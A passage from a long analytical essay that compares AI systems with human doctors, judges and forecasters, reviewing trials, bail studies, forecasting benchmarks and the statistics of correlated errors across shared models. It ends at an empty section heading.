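The colonoscopy figures come from a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews. Sánchez suggests AI helps with scans and colonoscopies because it points to a spot that a doctor can check at a glance. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain most of the results in the table.

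Teams of people and AI have done better in later trials. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a Stanford-led study of treatment decisions in which 46 doctors with a chatbot matched the chatbot alone, and both did better than 46 doctors with only internet search and medical references. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model picked the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. People who know less have more to gain from AI, and they may also be more willing to take its advice.

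Being ready to take advice is dangerous when the advice is wrong. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. On those scans, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real software is wrong far less often, so the effect in a clinic would be smaller. Still, a doctor with AI can do worse than the same doctor without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

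The best test of a language model in everyday care was in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned about half of 103 clinical officers to use a model that commented on their notes as they typed. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the model, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

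The officers wrote better notes and treatment plans with the model, but they ignored a lot of its good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most urgent warnings and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed it fully only 20% of the time. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

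### How many people do medical errors kill?

Defenders of medical AI often start from the number of patients human error already kills, but estimates of that number vary more than tenfold. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in US hospitals. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University estimated more than 250,000, which would have made medical error the country's third leading cause of death. In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year.

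Makary and Daniel counted different things from Rodwin's team. Makary and Daniel took death rates from a few earlier studies of harm in hospitals and scaled them up to all admissions. Rodwin's team pooled studies in which reviewers read the records of patients who had died and judged whether better care would have prevented the death. Many people who die after a mistake were already very ill, so the estimated death toll depends heavily on whether you count every death that followed an error or only those where the patient would otherwise have lived. Another estimate, which Sánchez quotes, is that diagnostic errors alone kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, but that figure isn't limited to deaths or to hospitals.

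The disagreement matters most for the claim that delaying AI leads to deaths. A tool that prevented a tenth of deaths from medical error would save about 2,200 people a year on Rodwin's figure and 25,000 on Makary and Daniel's. Neither figure is a human baseline, because a national total doesn't show how often doctors get a particular decision wrong. Each total also covers many kinds of error, and a given tool can prevent only some of them. Software that reads mammograms, for example, can't prevent a drug overdose on a ward.

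The human baseline may also change once doctors start using AI. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This is only one study, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But if using AI does erode doctors' skills, then when a hospital switches it off, its doctors will do worse than they did before the hospital introduced it.

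### A trial that would settle the question

The missing evidence is a comparison of doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same kind of real patients. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to three groups and enrol everyone who walks in, including people with nothing wrong:

- Doctors in the first group would work without AI but keep their references and colleagues.
- Doctors in the second group would have the same resources and the AI.
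- In the third group, the AI would question patients and propose a diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor would step in only when the AI or the patient asked for one.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a patient belonged to would count missed diagnoses, false alarms, hospital admissions and deaths over the following year.

No ethics committee should approve the third group straight away, particularly when hospitals have bought tools that did badly on their wards, such as a widely used sepsis alarm. Researchers could start by having the AI question patients in the waiting room and keeping its diagnoses sealed while doctors treated the patients as usual. If the sealed diagnoses were at least as good as the doctors', the full trial could go ahead.

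A trial that could detect a difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have to be very large. In Kenya, about 0.4% of patients in the group without AI died or went into hospital. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fifth, to 0.32%, would require around 88,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for similarities between patients at the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues similarly say that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Recruiting that many is feasible, since the MASAI trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 20 months.

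A bigger problem is that the model would be out of date before the trial ended, as o1 was when the Boston results appeared. For mammograms, this may not matter much. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of MASAI's software gave its top score to more of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but not to more of the interval cancers. For language models, the researchers could let clinics upgrade whenever a new version passed a fixed set of safety checks. The trial would then test a policy of using the best available model, which is the choice hospitals face.

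## Algorithms against judges and analysts

It is often hard to tell which decisions by judges and analysts were mistakes. Sometimes the outcome that would reveal a mistake never happens. A doctor who misses a tumour may find out within a year, but a judge who jails someone harmless before trial will almost never find out, because a person in jail cannot show how they would have behaved if released. In other cases, people disagree about what the right answer was.

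Bail decisions are the best-studied example of missing outcomes. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law generally limits the judge to considering how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime in the meantime, which an algorithm can also try to predict.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge hears 30 bail cases, releases 20 people and jails ten. Of the 20 released, four miss court or get arrested again. Nobody learns what the ten in jail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

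Suppose an algorithm would have released five of those ten and jailed five of the 20 instead, including three of the four who caused trouble. It would have prevented three failures, but some of the five people it released might have failed. The algorithm would have done better than the judge if two or fewer of them had failed, and worse if four or five had.

An analyst might estimate how many of the five jailed defendants would have failed if released by looking at released people of the same age with similar charges and records. If one in five of those people failed, the analyst would expect one failure among the defendants. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a threat one of them shouted at a witness. The estimate would then be too low, and the algorithm would look better than it is. If the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, like a tattoo,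 the estimate might be fine.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem using about 758,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. New York told its judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted that.

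Some of the findings do not require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then failed to appear in court.

To test the algorithm against the judges, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. With invented numbers, the comparison works like this:

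1. A lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court.
2. A strict judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 80 people, of whom 14 miss court.
3. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes everyone knows, and picks the ten it considers riskiest. Seven of them turn out to have missed court.
4. If the court had jailed those ten, 11 people would have missed court. The strict judge jailed the same number of people and had 14 failures.

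In comparisons of this kind using the real data, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges. But the method can only test which defendants to jail beyond those a lenient judge already jails. It can't show which of the people that every judge jails could safely be released.

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation that ranks all the defendants by risk. It suggests that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The projections rest on three assumptions:

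- Jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, apart from any allowance the researchers made for hidden differences.
- Judges want only what the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a risky defendant because his children have nobody else to care for them isn't making a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed part of this worry by showing that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities.
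- Judges would do what the algorithm recommended.

The last assumption is the easiest to check, because many American courts now give judges a risk score and let them overrule it.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in one American city, using records that start in October 2016. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

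This is better evidence for the human-baseline objection than a simulation, because these judges saw the score and could have improved on it. A court might still do best by letting only the judges who are good at overruling the score do so, but it would have to identify them from a limited number of cases each and persuade their colleagues to accept the arrangement.

Judges also react to how an algorithm presents its output. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that Kentucky judges could already see risk predictions when the state began adding explicit recommendations, and their decisions changed even though the predictions did not. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who release someone on official advice are partly protected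 from blame if it goes wrong.

The threat of losing office also affects whether judges follow algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and her colleagues found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the view that following the algorithm more often would bring large gains, although a short burst of extra detentions may be too small to show up in the misconduct figures.

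Parole tools have also had mixed results. According to *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, a carefully designed forecasting tool in Pennsylvania led to parole decisions that reduced violent and non-violent crime, while a tool in a New York prison wrongly kept low-risk people locked up.

### COMPAS against people recruited online

A well-known critique of risk scores compared one with human predictions. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people through an online marketplace, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* reports that participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.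 Pooling the participants' answers by majority vote raised their accuracy to 67%. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also matched COMPAS.

Police rearrested about 45% of the defendants in the Florida data within two years, so predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been right about 55% of the time. COMPAS was about ten percentage points more accurate than that. Both figures treat an arrest as proof of a crime, but police don't arrest everyone who commits one or patrol every neighbourhood equally.

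The result counts against COMPAS, but it doesn't show that judges would do as well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and without that feedback people did considerably worse than algorithms. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant.

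Judges work under the harder conditions. They have a thick file, learn about outcomes late if at all, and never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released. A judge could jail too many people for a whole career without receiving any evidence of it. The 2018 study is therefore a reason for courts to expect little from COMPAS, and the later one is a reason to expect less from unaided judgement.

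### Language models as judges

Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. An appeal may have no agreed correct answer at all, since two good judges can read the same papers and disagree about the right ruling.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fit the precedents.

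GPT-4o followed precedent and was barely affected by sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and gave precedent little weight. Law students who had taken the same test behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model into behaving more like a human judge.

A 2026 follow-up tested a newer GPT model on a technical question about which state's law governed a dispute. In some versions the law was a firm rule, such as applying the law of the place where an accident happened. In others it was a flexible standard, such as applying the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The model made no legal errors under either. The judges made some, and were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a firm rule, though that difference was not statistically significant.

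Whether the model is the better judge depends on what judges are supposed to do. Legal formalists think a judge should apply the law as it stands, so they see sympathy for a defendant as a source of error. Legal realists think judges inevitably weigh fairness and consequences, and many of them think judges should. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, saw the result as evidence of either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and suggested that these might be the same thing. Posner took up the question in an April 2026 lecture, and University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon.

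The war crimes experiment supports the formalists more than that even-handed reading suggests. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, and a judge who lets off a defendant for being likeable will presumably be harsher on a dislikeable one with the same case, which few people would call wise. Sentencing is different, because the law often requires judges to consider a defendant's remorse or hard childhood, and a model that ignored them would make a legal mistake. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o responds to sympathetic facts when the law makes them relevant.

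Precedent can also be wrong. Courts sometimes improve the law by refusing to extend an unjust decision, which a judge who always followed precedent would never do. A legal system could reasonably want strict consistency in routine cases and occasional departures from precedent in its highest courts.

The judges' results are also less certain than the model's. An experimenter can run a model hundreds of times, but the 31 judges were divided between sympathetic and unsympathetic versions, which left about 15 on each side. The judges also did not deliberate with colleagues, as they would on an appeal court.

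For now, the practical question is how judges use AI. In a survey reported in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026), 61.6% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Fewer than a quarter of the judges who received the survey answered it, so the true share could be quite different.

### The hungry judges

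People who think judges are highly inconsistent often cite a study of parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The success rate then fell towards zero and returned to about 65% after the judges took a meal break. If meal breaks fully explained this pattern, a prisoner's freedom would depend on when the judge last ate, and almost any algorithm would be an improvement.

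Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, and those prisoners succeeded less often whatever the time of day. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out another problem. Granting parole took about seven minutes on average and refusing it about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will fill the last few minutes with quick refusals, so the success rate would drop even if the judge weren't hungry or tired.

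Breaks may have some effect, but a fall from 65% to nearly zero is implausibly large, since anyone who regularly attended these hearings would surely have noticed. The study's original effect size should not be used in a human baseline. Defenders of AI who ask critics for proper comparisons should check their own evidence of human failure just as carefully. The disagreement among underwriters described in *Noise* is a much safer example of inconsistency.

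### AI against expert forecasters

Part of the work of intelligence and financial analysts is predicting events, and their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Researchers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

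The toughest human baseline is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

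AI likely caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability.

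Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's models. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally argue in teams and revise constantly.

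The most serious objection is that an AI system can copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the benchmark's 527 forecasters with those prices, using results up to August. Of the forecasters with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than the prices and none reliably beat them. Cassi's system and the typical superforecaster were about as accurate as the prices, so matching the superforecasters on these questions may mean only that both roughly matched the market. But AI had already matched the superforecasters in May on the benchmark's other questions, which concern data such as share prices and come with no market forecast to copy.

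Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by having paid professionals answer new questions alongside the bots each season. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities that a team of bots and a team of professionals gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome roughly a fifth less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

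| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Were professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published in December 2026, appears to be a tie. Judging by its p-value, the professionals could have been anywhere from about six points ahead to about six points behind. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would pass them in mid-2027. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Good Judgment's remark in July that professionals were winning these contests "by a large margin" was already out of date.

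AI systems have also begun to win open competitions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. A tournament win is weaker evidence than a head-to-head result, because entrants earn points partly for covering many questions for a long time, which a bot can do without getting bored.

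Some developers point to profits instead. Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, while FutureSearch, another company, gained 6% on $100,000 over the summer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes the founders who told him such stories. Real profits would mean that a system's forecasts contain information the market price doesn't reflect, so they are harder to explain away than a benchmark score. But we hear about the biggest winners and not about the people who lost money.

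### What forecasting scores say about analysts

A forecasting tournament gives participants questions that already have a deadline and an agreed way of settling them. An intelligence analyst has to notice which question matters, decide whether a source is lying, and explain the conclusion to a minister who will ask about it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* similarly notes that the company's business clients usually need a range of possible outcomes with reasons, whereas the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions.

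Intelligence work also has a version of the selective labels problem. If an analyst warns of an attack and the government tightens security, the attack may never happen. The warning then looks like a false alarm, even if it was right and prevented the attack. Scoring forecasts by what happened would therefore penalize analysts for useful warnings.

Even so, agencies can score much of what analysts write. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found them very accurate, though the analysts tended to be underconfident. Those analysts would be a better human baseline for intelligence work than the superforecasters, but nobody has published a comparison of AI with analysts who had the same secret files. The tournament results make it plausible that AI could match analysts at estimating probabilities from public information, but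 they provide very little evidence about how well it could find what an adversary is trying to hide.

The results carry over better to finance, where questions recur, answers come quickly and the market price is an obvious baseline. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, largely because it relied on market prices. An analyst who only repeats the price adds nothing to it. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they correctly gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market price implied a chance in the low 90s. This example proves little, because against a market price of 92%, being certain and right improves a Brier score by 0.0064, and being certain and wrong once would cancel 24 such wins.

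Another weakness of tests on past events is that a model may have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as a reason to distrust claims based on such tests. The Financial Times tried to avoid the problem by limiting the information available to the system.

### Tests that would settle it

A court could avoid the selective labels problem by assigning cases at random. Judges would decide half of the eligible cases and the algorithm the other half, with the same number of defendants released on each side. Researchers would then count everyone in each group who missed court or was arrested. They wouldn't need to know what any jailed defendant would have done, because the two groups would contain similar people. If 20% of the judges' group did either and the algorithm could reduce that to 15%, a trial with about 900 defendants in each group would have an 80% chance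 of detecting the difference. A court could exclude serious violent charges and start by comparing judges who see the algorithm's advice with judges who don't, since courts actually use algorithms to advise judges.

Studies of appeals need an agreed standard for what counts as an error before they need a larger sample. Researchers could ask experienced judges to rate rulings without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and count a ruling as an error only where nearly all the raters agreed that it was. They could also vary a defendant's sympathetic qualities in cases where the law makes them relevant and in cases where it doesn't. A wise judge should respond to them only in the first kind of case, while a merely soft-hearted one would respond in both. Researchers in Pakistan have already given randomly chosen judges access to a chatbot and linked the results to court records, so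 experiments in working courts are possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. The round would be most informative if the superforecasters could work in teams and update their forecasts, if the AI systems couldn't see market prices, and if some questions came from officials and investors who needed the answers. An intelligence agency could run the same contest privately. It could give the same files to analysts, analysts with AI, and AI alone, then seal their forecasts and open them a year later. In finance, firms could publish each AI forecast before the event, and outsiders could check whether combining it with the market price predicted better than the price alone.

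## Errors that strike many people at once

A court that assigned bail cases at random to judges or an algorithm could find out whether the algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but not what would happen if 200 courts adopted it. Many critics think that all 200 would then make the same mistakes, while separate judges would not. The usual term for many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar models is algorithmic monoculture. An error rate can't reveal the danger of shared mistakes, because it is the same whether 1,000 mistakes happen in one afternoon or over ten years.

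### How a small correlation changes the total

Suppose an organisation makes *N* decisions, each with a chance *p* of being wrong. The correlation *r* measures how far the errors go together. It is 0 when knowing that one decision was wrong tells you nothing about the others, and 1 when the decisions are always right or wrong together. The expected number of mistakes is *Np* whatever the correlation. The variance of the total, which measures how widely it swings, is

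*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each decision adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance on its own account, and *r* times as much again for each of the *N* − 1 other decisions it might go wrong with. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 1,000 decisions with a 5% error rate, it works out like this:

| Correlation between errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
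| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it more than triples the standard deviation, because each decision has 999 others to go wrong with.

Because a batch can't have fewer than zero mistakes, a standard deviation of 69 around an average of 50 usually means many good batches and a few very bad ones. For example, the correlation would be 0.1 if the system made about 34 mistakes in 19 batches out of 20 and about 350 in the twentieth.

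Twenty batches contain about 1,000 mistakes whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlation can still change the total harm, because that also depends on how many mistakes people catch. If the staff can correct at most 100 mistakes per batch, they will catch practically all of the independent ones. With the correlated errors, the twentieth batch will exceed that limit, and about 250 people will be harmed. On the other hand, 350 mistakes with a single cause are hard to miss, and whoever finds the cause can prevent the next 350, whereas 50 unrelated mistakes in every batch might continue indefinitely.

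Correlation also makes a good record less reassuring. If the errors in a test of 1,000 cases have a correlation of 0.1, the test estimates the error rate about as precisely as ten independent cases would. Rare shared failures are even less likely to show up in a record. If a car company has a 1% chance each year of sending out a faulty update that kills 500 people, that risk adds five expected deaths a year, but the company has about a 90% chance of going a decade without such an update.

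### When everyone adopts the better tool

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, and Manish Raghavan proved that a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone who adopts it worse off. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) write in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet produce worse results overall than noisy, independent judges.

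In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two mediocre. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Human recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time, and recruiters at different firms judge independently. An algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time and last 20% of the time, so it is better than a recruiter. But if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, so when it ranks her last, neither firm hires her.

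| Who ranks the candidates | Firm A's chance of hiring her | Firm B's chance of hiring her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both firms | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm at A, recruiters at B | 56% | 37% | 93% |
| Algorithm at both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm improves its chances of hiring well by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both switch, and both do worse than when they relied on recruiters. The recruiters' mistakes had been useful, because when one firm overlooked a candidate, the other could still consider her.

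The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. If the algorithm in the example ranked her first 90% of the time and last the other 10%, the firms would hire her 90% of the time and would be right to switch. The trap arises only when the algorithm is somewhat better than people and its mistakes are much less varied. If recruiters at different firms already overlook the same candidates, switching to the algorithm loses less variety.

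Another worry is that systems built from shared components may keep failing the same people. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found evidence that they do. Their measure compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, about one qualified applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five, but if they all use the same model for the same job, one in five is.

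An applicant needs only one job, so five rejections do far more harm when they all fall on one person than when they are spread across five. The same is true of loans and rented homes, but not of mammograms or taxi rides, where each person faces one decision and a shared model can't reject her repeatedly.

### How much today's models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

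Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Employers who each buy the best model available may therefore make many of the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

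Overlapping errors also make one model less useful as a check on another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading less accurate models gives them too much credit, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a hospital runs two models, each wrong on 5% of scans, and sends a scan to a doctor only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of scans. If the correlation is 0.4, both will be wrong on about 2.2%, nearly nine times as many.

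Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same pool of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, almost nobody would have missed out on all 20 interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants did.

That result is less alarming than it looks, because firms that all ranked applicants perfectly would rightly interview the same quarter and reject the same 75%. Exclusion is an error only when the excluded person deserved an interview. Kim and colleagues compared the models with human ratings of the applications and found that the models' departures from those ratings were strongly correlated. But if a human rater had misjudged an application, every accurate model would have seemed to make the same mistake about it. Kim and colleagues also mention a theoretical argument by two of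 them, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, that monoculture can be good for applicants on average. The people whom every firm wants can choose among several offers but take only one job each, so about as many people still get hired.

Copies of the same model overlap even more. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model, made by Meta, bet against one another on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. To turn this into an effective number of independent forecasters, they divided the number of copies by the factor in square brackets in the variance formula:

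10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Adding copies hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single copy.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing different companies' models lowered it to about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Telling ten copies to play different parts, such as a sceptic or a specialist, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Microsoft's diagnostic system uses the same method, with one model playing a panel of five doctors.

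This was a small workshop study, and its figure of 1.4 may not hold in other settings. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably exaggerates the overlap because models pick up the same myths from the internet. The study also didn't test forecasts of real events, and its models were far weaker than today's best.

Developers might be able to build models that fail on different cases, but according to Cohen and colleagues, whether this works depends on why a model fails. If it fails on a case because of random choices made during training, retraining it with new random choices can produce a model that succeeds. But if the training data contained nobody like the applicant, employers need more data, and buying five models trained on the same data won't help. Suppose qualified people with a certain unusual background make up one in 1,000 of the population. A random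 sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

### People also make the same mistakes

Defenders of AI can reply that people's errors have never been independent of one another. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so a mistake in a guideline reaches thousands of clinics. Many drivers crash when the same road ices over. A name that puts off one prejudiced recruiter will put off others, and applicants were rejected everywhere for the same bad reason long before computers.

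*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares how closely errors correlate among AI models and among people. Spiro gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for people. The gap is probably real, but his measure exaggerates it. He defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Surprising events also make everybody wrong in the same direction. The range for people comes from earlier research, which may not have measured errors in the same way.

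Spiro also found that the models were biased on much the same kinds of question as people had been before ChatGPT existed. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five categories of question, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, though, some of what critics call monoculture is ordinary human error, which AI repeats more uniformly.

We can apply the correlations to the example of the five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. The chances below come from the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated yes-or-no decisions.

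| Correlation between the employers' errors | Where the figure comes from | Chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | Lower figure that Spiro cites for people | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | Higher figure that Spiro cites for people | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | Different companies' models, in Begin and colleagues | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | Copies of one model, in Begin and colleagues | 11% |
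| 1 | One model giving everyone the same answer | 20% |

None of these correlations comes from hiring, so the table only illustrates how much they matter. Assuming that people err independently greatly exaggerates the danger of a shared model. If the human correlation is 0.3, a shared model would have to wrongly reject about 2.3% of qualified applicants, instead of 20%, to leave no more of them without an offer than human decision-makers do. That is a demanding standard, but a good model might meet it. If people's errors were independent, the model could wrongly reject only one in 3,000, which is unattainable.

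Human errors could also become more alike if recruiters and doctors all start asking the same few chatbots. Their mistakes would come to resemble the chatbots' mistakes, and the human baseline would lose the variety that critics value. Spiro looked for this among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT came out and found no clear sign of it, but he estimates that his study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Those forecasters were also much more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

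### Too much agreement, compared with what?

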